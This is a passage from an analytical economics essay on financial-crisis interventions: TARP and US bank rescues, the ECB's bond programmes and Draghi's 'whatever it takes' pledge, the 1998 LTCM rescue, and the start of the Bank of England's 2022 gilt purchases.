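The AIG figure covers only TARP's part of that rescue, so it is compatible with the overall profit that Geithner reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, gives more exact totals in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023). TARP paid out $443.5 billion and had a lifetime cost of $31.1 billion. These totals exclude another $2.1 billion in administrative costs.

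A profit on the bank investments does not show that the terms were fair to taxpayers. An insurer that charges too little still makes money in a year without fires. In April 2009, CBO expected the programme to cost $356 billion, according to *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP* (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget). The eventual cost was near the low end of what analysts had thought possible at the start. In *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, Calomiris and Khan (2015) argue that ordinary accounting understates the cost because it leaves out the risk taxpayers bore, as well as any extra risk that rescued banks took later.

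Liang and colleagues compare the US downturn with those in past banking crises in advanced economies. In those crises, output per person fell by an average of 9.6 per cent and took 7.3 years to recover. In the United States it fell by 5.5 per cent and recovered in less than six years. They also cite a simulation by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi, who estimated that total output would have fallen by about 11.5 per cent, instead of 4 per cent, without the government's measures.

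None of this evidence isolates the effect of TARP, the FDIC guarantee or the stress tests. Veronesi and Zingales value the October package as a whole. The accounts show only what the government paid and received. The simulation covers every policy together, including interest-rate cuts and the stimulus, and its result depends on assumptions about how those policies work. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the measures interacted too much to separate their effects. They held posts at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the New York Reserve Bank during the crisis, and Swagel, who had helped to write the early rescue memo, was director of CBO when it published the final accounting. The White House budget office reached almost the same total, so his role is more of a reason for caution about the review's favourable verdict than about the accounts.

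### Would nationalisation have been better?

Many economists wanted the government to take over the weakest banks temporarily. Paul Krugman, whom Geithner calls the leader of this group, argues again in his review of Geithner's memoir for The New York Review of Books that the government needed to rescue the banks but not their shareholders. If taxpayers took the risk, they should own the banks and collect any profit. Governments had often taken over banks this way in earlier crises, and the American government had done nearly the same with AIG.

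Clark and colleagues give several reasons for refusing to nationalise the banks. No law allowed the government to take over a very large bank holding company in an orderly way, as the FDIC could with smaller banks. If creditors of one bank lost money, creditors of other banks might run. New investors would stay away if the government might wipe them out. Governments also find it hard to sell firms they have nationalised, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

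The argument about creditors is a strong objection to plans that would have imposed losses on them, but it does not apply to Krugman's plan, in which only shareholders would have lost money. The lack of a legal procedure and the difficulty of getting out are stronger objections to his plan. The two sides were also closer than they seemed. If private investors had not provided capital, the Treasury's backstop could have made it the majority owner of some banks. For that case, officials had prepared a further plan, which needed only the Treasury secretary's signature, for the FDIC to finance the sale of bad assets out of a bank such as Citigroup.

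Krugman has since conceded the point about the stress tests: "He was right; I was wrong". He still finds their success somewhat mysterious, because the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s cost taxpayers around 5 per cent of GDP and this much larger crisis cost less than a tenth of that. The banks could survive without nationalisation, as he now accepts, but nationalisation might also have worked and given the public more of the eventual profit.

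### Banks recovered before households

Krugman's larger criticism is that ending the panic did not bring back prosperity. Before the crisis, most analysts expected the economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. By 2014 growth had averaged barely 1 per cent, and national income was about $1.7 trillion a year lower than expected. He blames household debt, because families who had borrowed too much were cutting their spending to repay it. Confidence in banks could not change that, but larger and longer public spending, or relief for mortgage borrowers, might have. He thinks Geithner was lukewarm about the extra spending and nearly hostile to mortgage relief, despite what Geithner's memoir claims.

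Liang and colleagues partly answer this by pointing to some research that finds American growth had begun to slow before the crisis, because productivity was rising more slowly and fewer people were in the workforce. If so, part of the $1.7 trillion would have been missing even without the crisis. But they also describe the recovery as lacklustre, and their comparison with past crises sets a low standard. Krugman is probably right that capital and guarantees were the wrong tools for household debt. This limits the case for overwhelming force, but it is not a reason to avoid using it to stop a run.

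The order of the rescues also struck many people as unfair, and some asked, "where's my bailout?" Clark and colleagues answer that the firms most to blame are usually the ones in most danger, so any rescue of the financial system rewards them. They also argue that households and businesses could not recover while banks and credit markets were broken. This is a good reason to have helped the banks first in October 2008, but it does not explain why the number of families receiving help peaked only in 2012 and 2013, or why mortgage programmes paid out $31 billion of the $50 billion that the Treasury had first committed. According to a study that Liang and colleagues cite, the main programme led to a million extra loan modifications and 600,000 fewer foreclosures by the end of 2012, so earlier help would probably have been worthwhile.

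### Emergency powers after the crisis

Congress responded to the anger by restricting the tools officials had used. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as Judge describes it, the Federal Reserve can no longer use its emergency power to save a single firm, as it did with Bear Stearns and AIG. It needs the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency lending programme. The FDIC can guarantee bank debt widely again only if two-thirds of its board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's find that inaction would seriously harm financial stability or the economy, and if other conditions are met. The Act also lets the government wind down a failing financial firm that is not a bank, a power it lacked in 2008.

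Judge thinks these limits make sense as a demand for accountability but leave officials without enough power to stop a panic. She proposes a two-year guarantee power that the Treasury secretary could use only after consulting the president and deciding that the financial system was in danger and private help was not available. A majority of the leaders of any major regulator could force the secretary to consider whether those conditions were met. The secretary would choose which debts to cover and on what terms, and would report to Congress within a year on what had gone wrong and what should follow. Judge gives the power to the Treasury because it answers to an elected president, and because a central bank that chooses whom to help may lose the independence it needs to set interest rates.

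A guarantee would have given the government useful time in the autumn of 2008, when Congress had to vote before the Treasury knew where the losses were or how it would deal with them. The stress tests that later supplied much of that information took about three months. A two-year guarantee starting with the rescue of the money market funds would have lasted until September 2010, more than a year after the test results.

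Judge sets a limit because officials often delay when they can. In the savings and loan crisis, regulators kept insolvent lenders open for years, and closing them eventually cost about $153 billion. A study she cites estimates that closing failing banks sooner could have saved the FDIC more than a third of its costs from bank failures between 2007 and 2014.

A guarantee could also make it harder to recapitalize banks afterwards. It would not cover a bank's capital shortfall, so Congress would still have to vote for the money, and in 2008 Congress did so only because markets were collapsing. Once a guarantee had calmed markets, the pressure on Congress would have to come from the guarantee's approaching expiry date.

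## The euro area from 2010 to 2012: limited bond purchases and then "whatever it takes"

During the American panic, few investors doubted that the United States could keep its promises, because it borrows in dollars and can create them. Governments in the euro area gave up the equivalent power when they adopted a common currency. From early 2010, investors lost confidence in Greece, then Ireland and Portugal, and later Spain and Italy. For more than two years, European governments and the European Central Bank (ECB) responded with one limited measure after another. In the summer of 2012, the ECB offered to buy government bonds without a preset limit, and the panic subsided even though the ECB bought no bonds under this offer.

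### Why a government can suffer a run

De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, argue that members of a monetary union are fragile because they borrow in a currency they do not control. Investors know that the Bank of England can supply pounds if the British government runs short. Spain cannot order the ECB to supply euros, so it cannot guarantee that it will have the cash when a bond falls due. Mexico was in a similar position in 1994, when it needed dollars.

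Suppose a government owes €100 billion, and its budget leaves €4 billion a year to pay interest. If investors trust it and accept 3 per cent, it pays €3 billion and its debt slowly falls. If they fear default and demand 7 per cent, its interest bill will eventually reach €7 billion, and its debt will grow until the government defaults. The higher rate may also cause a recession, which reduces tax revenue and makes default come sooner.

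This run is slower than a run on a bank. A bondholder who sells gets her money from another investor, and the government repays the debt only when the bond matures. Italy's debt had an average maturity of about seven years in 2010. If the government in the example replaces a seventh of its debt each year, paying 7 per cent interest instead of 3 adds less than €0.6 billion to its costs in the first year. It is in immediate danger only if nobody will buy the roughly €14 billion of new bonds it has to sell that year. Officials therefore had more time than they would have had with a failing investment bank, which is one reason they could keep taking small steps for so long.

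To test the theory, De Grauwe and Ji compared euro area countries with 14 developed countries that had their own currencies, using quarterly figures from 2000 to late 2011. They measured each country's spread, the difference between the interest rate on its ten-year bonds and the German rate. They then estimated how far debt, growth, competitiveness and the balance of foreign payments could explain the spread. From 2010, spreads in Greece, Portugal and Ireland rose far more than these factors predicted, and the rises came in bursts. Nothing similar happened in the countries with their own currencies, even though some had equally high and rising debts.

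The comparison supports the theory but does not show how much of the rise was panic. De Grauwe and Ji attribute to market sentiment whatever their measures of economic health leave unexplained, so they also count as sentiment any real weakness they did not measure. For example, Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, and a guarantee does not appear in the debt ratio until the losses arrive. Investors had also ignored differences in debt before 2008, so part of the later rise may have corrected an earlier mistake. Gilbert (2019), in *Euro area sovereign risk spillovers before and after the ECB's OMT announcement*, concludes that economists have not reached a consensus on how much of the rise was self-fulfilling.

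### Greek loans, rescue funds and the first bond purchases

In early May 2010, after months of vaguer promises, euro area governments and the IMF agreed to lend Greece €110 billion in return for spending cuts and tax increases. The loan did not calm investors, who were already selling Portuguese and Irish bonds.

The following weekend, ministers agreed on rescue funds for the whole euro area. The largest, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), could lend up to €440 billion, which it would borrow against guarantees from member governments. A smaller European Union fund and an expected contribution from the IMF brought the total to €750 billion. That was large relative to the debts of Greece, Ireland and Portugal, but Italy alone owed about €1.6 trillion. Italy and Spain were also among the guarantors, so if either needed a rescue, the EFSF would lose some of its guarantees just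 as it needed more.

On Monday 10 May the ECB added the Securities Markets Programme (SMP), under which it bought government bonds from investors. The ECB (2010) said the programme was meant to repair malfunctioning markets without changing monetary policy. It promised to withdraw as much money from the banking system as the purchases put in, and it did not say how much it would buy. By July 2011 it held about €75 billion of bonds, apparently all Greek, Irish or Portuguese. Despite the purchases, Ireland had needed rescue loans in November 2010 and Portugal in May 2011.

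Then the selling spread to Italy and Spain. According to The Irish Times' *ECB ready to start buying Italian and Spanish bonds*, modest purchases in the first week of August 2011 did not stop it. On Sunday 7 August the ECB (2011) welcomed new reform promises from the Italian and Spanish governments and signalled that it would start buying their bonds. In the same statement, which EMG.rs (2011) reprinted, it called on governments to have the EFSF ready to buy bonds too, once the fund had the power.

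Yields on two-year Italian and Spanish debt (the annual returns investors earn at current prices) fell by about a percentage point when the ECB extended the programme, but by the autumn they had climbed to around 7 per cent. The ECB's holdings peaked at €219.5 billion in February 2012. Its Italian and Spanish bonds amounted to 6 to 7 per cent of each country's debt.

### Three-year loans to banks

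Mario Draghi, an Italian economist who became president of the ECB in November 2011, dealt first with the banks. On 8 December the ECB offered them three-year loans instead of the usual loans of weeks or months. Under these longer-term refinancing operations (LTROs), a bank could borrow as much as its collateral allowed. Banks borrowed €489 billion on 21 December and another €530 billion on 29 February 2012. About half of this replaced shorter ECB loans, so net lending rose by roughly €520 billion.

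The ECB meant the loans to support lending to businesses and households, but they also gave banks a way to finance governments. A Spanish bank could borrow from the ECB at about 1 per cent, buy Spanish government bonds that paid several times as much, and pledge the bonds as collateral for the loan. French president Nicolas Sarkozy openly suggested that governments could turn to their banks for money. Between September 2011 and June 2012, Spanish banks added €66 billion of their own government's debt, about a tenth of the total outstanding, and Italian banks added €86 billion.

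This supported bond prices at first but tied each government more closely to its banks. If a bank has €5 billion of capital and owns €20 billion of government bonds, a 25 per cent fall in their price wipes out its capital. The government may then have to rescue the bank but be unable to borrow the money to do it. The loans gave the bank cash but did not replace the lost capital.

Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, also review research on how banks used the money they borrowed from the ECB. Lending to Italian firms rose by about 2 per cent. Banks in France borrowed €153 billion and increased lending by about €15 billion. The ECB later tied similar loans to how much a bank lent to the private sector.

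### Draghi's pledge and the programme behind it

By July 2012 investors were asking whether the euro would survive. Spain had requested up to €100 billion from its partners for its banks, and its two-year bonds yielded more than 6.8 per cent. Part of that yield may have compensated investors for redenomination risk, the danger that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency. Suppose investors saw a one-in-ten chance that Spain would leave within two years, and expected its new currency to lose 40 per cent of its value. Their expected loss would be 4 per cent, so they would want about two percentage points of extra interest a year. A believable promise to keep the euro intact would remove that extra interest without any bond purchases.

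On 26 July 2012, Mario Draghi told an investment conference in London that, within its mandate, the ECB was ready to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough" (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*). He did not mention a bond-buying programme or an amount, but he did explain why the ECB might have the legal authority to act. European treaties prohibit the ECB from financing governments but make it responsible for monetary policy. Draghi argued that if fear of a break-up kept Spanish interest rates high whatever the ECB did with its own rate, reducing the extra interest caused by that fear fell within its mandate.

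On 2 August he said that the ECB might buy bonds on a scale "adequate to reach its objective". The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the details on 6 September. Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the ECB would buy bonds with one to three years left to run, with no preset limit on the amount. It accepted the same treatment as private bondholders if a government defaulted. As before, it would drain the money its purchases created. It ended the SMP the same day.

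Before the ECB would buy its bonds, a government had to agree to a reform programme with the EFSF or its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). The ECB would stop buying if the government broke the terms. Even when a government complied, the ECB kept full discretion over whether to start, continue or suspend purchases. No country had applied by May 2019, when Gilbert published his study.

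The pledge fits Gorton's description of overwhelming force. It came with more conditions than Paulson's authority over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the ECB could create the money it promised.

### What the announcements did to bond yields

An event study estimates a policy's effect from price changes in a short period around its announcement. Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, examined daily yields from January 2007 to February 2013. They measured changes on the day of each of the three OMT announcements and the day after, and controlled for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. Two-year yields fell by about two percentage points in Italy and Spain, and ten-year yields by about one. German and French yields did not change significantly. The falls persisted over a five-day period.

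Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied a similar method to all three ECB programmes. They measured changes from the close of the day before each announcement to the close of the day after.

| Announcement | Italy, 2-year | Spain, 2-year | Italy, 10-year | Spain, 10-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMP, 10 May 2010 | −80 | −87 | −31 | −51 |
| SMP extended, 7 August 2011 | −103 | −115 | −92 | −98 |
| **SMP total** | −183 | −202 | −123 | −149 |
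| LTRO hint, 1 December 2011 | −46 | −79 | −34 | −58 |
| LTRO decision, 8 December 2011 | +30 | +28 | +35 | +32 |
| **LTRO total** | −16 | −51 | +1 | −26 |
| Draghi's pledge, 26 July 2012 | −116 | −113 | −48 | −63 |
| Purchases suggested, 2 August 2012 | −64 | −98 | +11 | +12 |
| OMT terms, 6 September 2012 | −21 | −37 | −46 | −78 |
| **OMT total** | −201 | −248 | −83 | −129 |

*Changes in yields, in basis points. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rounded entries.*

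The LTROs supplied far more cash than the SMP but moved yields much less. These figures probably understate their effect somewhat. News about the loans leaked over several weeks, and the new Italian prime minister, Mario Monti, announced an austerity plan between the two dates.

The SMP results are more surprising because a limited programme, which the ECB presented as a way to repair markets, lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields almost as much as the OMT, an unlimited promise to save the currency, and lowered ten-year yields more. In Ireland and Portugal, the SMP announcements lowered two-year yields by more than 500 basis points, against about 70 for the OMT. But those two countries were already relying on rescue loans in 2012, and the OMT would cover them only once they were regaining access to the bond market.

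Part of the SMP's apparent success was due to other measures. The ECB first announced the programme just as markets learned about the €750 billion of rescue money, and it announced new loans to banks in the same statement. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, praised governments, the European Commission and the ECB together for that weekend's measures in *Unprecedented anti-crisis measures demonstrate strong support for the euro* (2010). The ECB apparently bought no Italian or Spanish bonds for another fifteen months. The August 2011 extension is a cleaner test for these two countries, although their governments promised reforms at about the same time. On that date, two-year yields fell about half as much as they did over the three OMT announcements.

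Event studies also measure a change in beliefs, so the result depends on what investors expected beforehand. If they had given a programme a 50 per cent chance, yields would move by only half its full effect when it was announced. An effect measured over two days also does not show whether the policy will still hold yields down three months later.

Share prices suggest that investors saw a difference between the programmes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues find that European shares rose by about 13 per cent on average around the OMT announcements and by 4 per cent around those of the SMP. Shares in companies outside finance also rose, so the gains did not only reflect the higher value of banks' government bonds.

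### Why the limited programme did not end the crisis

The SMP may have been too small. The ECB never said how much it would buy, so investors had to guess from its weekly purchase figures when it would stop. A partial backstop works best when creditors have different information, but bond investors all watched the same prices and figures. Anyone who thought the ECB would stop at a few hundred billion euros had a reason to sell while it was still buying.

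The ECB also seemed to want someone else to take over its bond purchases, since in August 2011 it appealed to governments to prepare the EFSF to make them. It had reason to be cautious, because Italy's government diluted part of its promised austerity package once the purchases had begun. The ECB could then either stop buying, which would alarm investors, or continue and lose its influence over the government. The OMT addressed this problem by requiring a formal agreement before any purchases, but this made the promise less certain.

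Bond purchases could do harm if the ECB had seniority, the right to be repaid before other creditors, just as central bank lending did in the example of the bank whose loans would pay only 90. Suppose a government owes 100 and would pay only 60 in a default. If private investors hold all the bonds, they recover 60 cents on the euro. If the ECB buys 20 and insists on full repayment, private investors share the remaining 40 on claims of 80 and recover 50 cents. If it buys 40, they recover 33 cents. In February 2012, shortly before private holders of Greek bonds lost more than half of their face value, the ECB exchanged its own Greek bonds for new ones that were exempt from the losses. The OMT's promise of equal treatment was supposed to remove investors' fear of being repaid after the ECB, although the ECB has never had to prove it would accept a loss.

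Another study, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite, found that the Greek bonds the ECB bought in 2010 rose in price while those it did not buy fell. The other bonds may have fallen because investors feared the ECB would be repaid before them, or because few investors were willing to switch between bonds. In either case, the purchases did not persuade investors that Greek debt as a whole had become safer.

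Doubts about the survival of the euro are harder to assess. Krishnamurthy and colleagues broke down the falls in yields by comparing bonds that carry different risks. A Spanish government bond issued in dollars under foreign law can default, but Spain cannot convert it into a new currency. To estimate the risk of such a conversion, called redenomination risk, they also used the bonds and default insurance of large, safe companies, such as the Italian energy group ENI and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. They attribute the rest to segmentation, meaning that too few willing buyers were left in the market for those bonds.

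Across Italy, Spain and Portugal, they attribute half of the fall in yields under the SMP and the OMT together to lower segmentation, 37 per cent to lower default risk and 13 per cent to lower redenomination risk. For Italy they find almost no effect on redenomination risk, although Draghi had used that risk to justify the OMT. Their estimate relies on a few companies' securities, and the three parts affect one another, since fear of a break-up also makes default more likely. It is still evidence against the view that the SMP failed mainly because it did not address the risk of a euro break-up. The August 2011 extension lowered yields almost entirely by reducing segmentation, and such a gain probably depends on the buyer staying in the market.

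The SMP may also have kept lowering yields while other news pushed them up by more. In October 2011 European leaders agreed with banks on a 50 per cent write-down of their Greek bonds, which showed investors that a euro country could default. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite research using the ECB's records that found large changes in yields when the ECB bought bonds. Without the purchases, Italian yields might have passed 7 per cent sooner. The SMP did not end the crisis, but the path of yields alone cannot show which of its weaknesses mattered most.

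Gilbert provides better evidence that the OMT changed how investors behaved. He measured how Spanish and Italian yields reacted within minutes of domestic news between 2009 and 2016, then tracked the effect on other countries over the next days. Before the OMT, bad news, particularly from Spain, raised yields across much of the euro area, with the effect peaking after two or three days. Afterwards, these effects became smaller and shorter among the most vulnerable countries and disappeared elsewhere. Saka and colleagues had found a similar change in a simpler study of Spanish news. Large-scale ECB bond purchases from 2015 could explain some of the later calm, but Gilbert gets the same result using only shorter periods around the OMT announcement.

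### Did words alone do it?

Draghi is often credited with ending the crisis with one sentence, and the timing of the fall in yields partly supports this. Of the total fall in two-year yields over the three OMT dates, 58 per cent in Italy and 46 per cent in Spain came around his London speech, before the programme existed. Most of the fall in short-term yields had happened by the time the ECB published its terms. But Spanish ten-year yields fell more after the terms were published than after the speech, and Italian ten-year yields fell almost as much after the terms as after the speech.

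Governments had also acted before Draghi spoke. At a summit on 28 and 29 June 2012, leaders agreed to create a single supervisor for euro area banks and, once it existed, to let the ESM put capital into banks directly, which could break the link between weak banks and weak governments. According to *The bond market consequences of Mr Draghi*, a note from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the summit materially affected short-term Italian and Spanish yields. In his speech, Draghi called the summit "a real success" and cited it as proof that governments were making the euro irreversible. Yet Spanish yields were extremely high again four weeks after the summit, so it had not been enough to end the panic. The summit probably made Draghi's promise more believable, because the ECB could not keep the currency together if governments were unwilling to do so.

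On 27 July, the day after the speech, German chancellor Angela Merkel and French president François Hollande said they were determined to do everything to protect the euro area. Both event studies include the day after each announcement, so their estimates of the speech's effect also include the effect of this statement. Investors cared about German support at least as much as Draghi's choice of words. The ECB can create euros, but Germany could have fought the programme in court or refused to finance the rescue funds it depended on.

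German opposition threatened the OMT. Currency Thoughts' *ECB Fleshes Out a New Facility to Buy Sovereign Bonds* (2012) reported a single dissenter in the ECB's vote, presumably German. Jens Weidmann, president of Germany's central bank, had already objected in public that such purchases came close to financing governments. On 12 September Germany's constitutional court allowed the country to join the ESM. In early 2014 the same court said it thought the OMT exceeded the ECB's powers, and it asked the European Court of Justice to rule. That court upheld the programme in June 2015. For almost three years, investors relied on a promise that might have been illegal, and Italian and Spanish yields kept falling. But by then the economies were recovering and investors expected other ECB purchases, so the falling yields are weaker evidence of faith in the OMT than they appear.

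The conditions weakened the promise but also made it possible. Draghi's statement of 6 September, *Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*, called governments' adherence to their commitments and the rescue funds' support "necessary conditions" for the purchases. A government might be too proud to apply for support, or its partners might refuse it. But an offer without conditions would have faced stronger opposition in Germany and might have encouraged governments to delay reforms. Gilbert points out that the link with the ESM also meant an insolvent country would have to restructure its debts before it could get help. This limited the ECB's promise to the problem the ECB could solve, a run on governments that could repay their debts if investors gave them time.

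The ECB spent nothing, but the speech was credible because the ECB could create as much money as it needed and the most powerful government in the euro area did not stop it. We don't know whether the OMT would have worked in practice, because no government tested how quickly its partners would agree on terms or how many bonds the ECB would buy.

### What the rescue cost

Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that the SMP and the OMT raised the value of bonds and shares by about €1 trillion, at a cost of at most €275 billion to taxpayers in the stronger countries. These are gains in market prices over a few days, not in output, and most of them depend on investors having judged the programmes correctly. Using a statistical model of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, Altavilla and colleagues find that the OMT led to significant increases in output and credit in Italy and Spain over three years,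 with limited effects in France and Germany. But they assume that without the OMT, two-year yields would have stayed two percentage points higher for all three years, which the event study cannot show.

The delay also did harm. High interest rates pushed governments into austerity during a recession, and the euro area economy was still shrinking in the spring of 2012. An earlier promise might have prevented some of this harm, but it is less clear that the ECB could have made one in 2010, before governments had built a rescue fund, agreed on common bank supervision or seen the smaller measures fail.

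The OMT also repaired banks only partly. When government bonds rose in price, banks that owned many of them gained capital without a vote on a bailout. Acharya, Eisert, Eufinger and Hirsch (2019), in *Whatever It Takes*, found that those still short of capital afterwards lent more to weak firms that were already their customers, often on unusually cheap terms. These firms mostly kept the money as cash instead of investing or hiring. Healthy firms in industries with many such borrowers did worse.

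A weak bank has a motive for this. Suppose it has €8 billion of capital, must hold at least €6 billion, and has lent €5 billion to firms that will probably never repay more than half. If it records the €2.5 billion loss, its capital falls to €5.5 billion, below the minimum. If it lends the firms a little more so that they can pay their interest, the old loans still look sound and the bank appears to have enough capital.

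The research shows that stopping the run on governments still left banks with too little capital, which was a separate problem. It does not show that the OMT made the economy worse than it would otherwise have been. If bond prices had kept falling, the same banks would have had even less capital, and some might have failed. American regulators published bank stress tests, backed by a promise of capital, within eight months of Lehman's failure. The ECB did not complete its review of the large euro area banks until October 2014, more than two years after Draghi's speech.

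## Measured interventions: a hedge fund in 1998, British government bonds in 2022 and American banks in 2023

Some threats to the financial system have passed without a promise on the scale of Draghi's. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the creditors of a failing hedge fund, who paid for its rescue. In 2022 the Bank of England bought government bonds for thirteen working days and stopped on the date it had announced. In March 2023 American authorities guaranteed every deposit at two failed banks but did not extend the guarantee to other banks. No wider panic followed the first two interventions, but another large bank failed seven weeks after the third.

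### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

A hedge fund invests money for wealthy people and institutions under fewer rules than an ordinary fund. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994 and looked for differences between interest rates that seemed unusually large. When corporate bonds yielded more than usual compared with US Treasuries, for example, it bought the corporate bonds, sold borrowed Treasuries, and made money if the difference shrank. Each trade earned little for its size, so the fund borrowed heavily to trade on a huge scale. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's returns at about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions.

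On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets to buy safe ones, and the differences that LTCM expected to shrink grew in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August. It ended the month with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, so a loss of less than 2 per cent on those assets would have made it insolvent. It also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates or share prices, with a combined face value of about $1.4 trillion.

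McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the rescue to Congress a week after it happened. On Sunday 20 September, officials from his bank and the Treasury visited the fund and found that its positions were much larger than other traders imagined. The fund might default as early as Wednesday. On Tuesday his staff invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to a meeting, and the Swiss bank UBS joined them. The four firms considered taking over the fund's positions, decided they couldn't, and drew up a plan for a joint investment as a last resort.

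By Wednesday evening, 14 banks and securities firms had agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund and control of it. Two others declined. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supplied the meeting rooms and urged the firms to find the least disruptive solution, but it offered no loan or guarantee.

The creditors had good reason to pay. LTCM estimated that its default would cost its 17 biggest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion in total, with some losing $300 million to $500 million each. The 14 firms paid an average of about $260 million. But each would have been better off if the others had paid for the rescue, and in the meantime each was demanding more collateral from the fund. Myron Scholes, a partner at LTCM, later wrote that the fund would have gone bankrupt if the Federal Reserve had not quickly restrained this behaviour. *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term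 Capital Management* (Haubrich, 2007) quotes his account. It comes from someone whose firm the meeting saved, at least for a while, but it does explain why a meeting could produce a rescue when the creditors' self-interest had not.

### What officials feared, and what critics doubt

McDonough worried about what LTCM's creditors would do after a default, and said that their own losses would not have justified his involvement. American bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from seizing a failed firm's assets, but it makes an exception for many derivatives. LTCM's trading partners could have ended their contracts at once and sold the collateral they held. A single dealer doing this might lose very little, but if more than 75 did it together, prices would fall while they sold, the collateral would no longer cover what the fund owed them, and investors who had never dealt with LTCM would lose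 money too. McDonough thought some credit markets might stop working for a day or more, which would make borrowing more expensive for American businesses.

This fear depended heavily on the timing. Federal Reserve chair Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, told the same hearing that the fund's trouble might hardly have attracted regulators' attention if it had come 18 months earlier. He said that fragile markets had lowered the threshold for acting. Even in those markets, he guessed that the chance of a systemic collapse was well below 50 per cent.

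Kevin Dowd, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that the fund would have survived anyway, because a group that included the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy it on the Wednesday morning. Buffett's offer would have left LTCM's partners with nothing, whereas the creditors' plan left the original owners 10 per cent. Dowd infers that the partners turned Buffett down because they expected better terms from the meeting at the Federal Reserve. But according to the journalist Roger Lowenstein, the bidders had drafted an offer for the management company, which did not own the investments, and their own lawyer withdrew the offer. McDonough also suspended the creditors' talks until the offer had lapsed. Dowd's suspicion is reasonable, since the partners knew of another plan, but he cannot show that the sale would have gone through.

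Other critics think that the banks could have absorbed the losses. Furfine (2001), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, used payment records to reconstruct overnight loans between American banks in 1998. The nine commercial banks that later joined the rescue borrowed less in the worst days of September, but they also lent more, which suggests that they chose to borrow less rather than being refused loans. Lenders apparently did not expect LTCM to bankrupt these banks. Haubrich cites Kho, Lee and Stulz, who found that the shares of four exposed banks fell when news of the fund's losses came out in early September, while the shares of other banks did not. Investors could therefore tell, at least roughly, which banks were at risk.

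This is fairly strong evidence that the big commercial banks would have survived, and a Federal Reserve review reached the same conclusion the following year. The evidence that the fund could have failed safely is weaker. Furfine's data leave out investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and neither study tests McDonough's main worry, that markets would stop working. Furfine also points out that lenders may have stayed calm because they expected the government to save the banks, which would weaken his evidence that no rescue was necessary.

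Since the meeting used no public money, even a modest chance of a market breakdown was enough to justify it, unless it encouraged much more risk-taking later. Greenspan told Congress that he did not see a significant increase in moral hazard. McDonough accepted that there had been some but thought the intervention worthwhile. In *Bailout of Long-Term Capital ... A Bad Precedent?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that protecting LTCM's creditors in 1998 made the crisis of 2008 worse. He may be right, but the creditors had to put in their own money and take over a fund that was making losses, so the precedent was much less generous than the rescues of 2008.

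The deal did not calm markets by itself. After it was announced, the banks that had joined it did worse on the stock market and paid more to borrow. On 29 September the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, although a senior official, Donald Kohn, had set out the case for half a point. It cut the rate by another quarter-point on 15 October, between its regular meetings, and again in November. A committee at the Bank for International Settlements later named the rate cuts, particularly the October one, among four main reasons why markets began to recover. The records of the October discussion suggest that LTCM was not the main reason for that cut. The deal probably prevented one dangerous failure, but the wider recovery needed lower interest rates across the economy.

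### Forced selling by British pension funds

In September 2022 the Bank of England faced a fire sale of some of the safest assets in Britain, government bonds known as gilts. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the prices of the longest-term ones fell fastest.

Pension schemes owned many of these bonds. A scheme that must pay pensions for decades can protect itself against changes in interest rates by holding bonds that pay out over the same period. Many schemes also wanted to keep money in shares and other assets, so they used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' cash investment would cover.

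Suppose a pension scheme puts £100 into a fund that borrows another £200 and buys £300 of gilts. The fund aims to hold gilts worth no more than three times its capital. If gilt prices fall by 10 per cent, its gilts are worth £270 and its capital is down to £70, so it holds almost four times its capital. To get back to three, it must get £20 from the pension scheme or sell £60 of gilts. If prices fell by 20 per cent instead, it would need £40 from the scheme or have to sell £120 of gilts. A rise in yields of about one percentage point would cut the price of a gilt by 20 per cent if its payments are on average 20 years away.

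The pension scheme itself may be no worse off. When interest rates rise, it needs less money today to pay the same pensions in future, and most schemes had other assets they could use to support the fund. But they often needed days or weeks to sell those assets and transfer the cash. In the meantime, the funds had to sell gilts, which pushed prices down and forced other funds to sell too. The funds were illiquid, much like the solvent bank in the earlier example, although their lenders wanted more collateral rather than their money back.

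On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy long-dated gilts on whatever scale was necessary, in daily auctions that would end on 14 October. According to HM Treasury's *Update on Recent Bank of England Asset Purchases* (2022), the government authorised up to £100 billion of extra purchases and agreed to cover any losses. The Bank had been about to start selling gilts from its own large holdings, but postponed the sales until the end of October.

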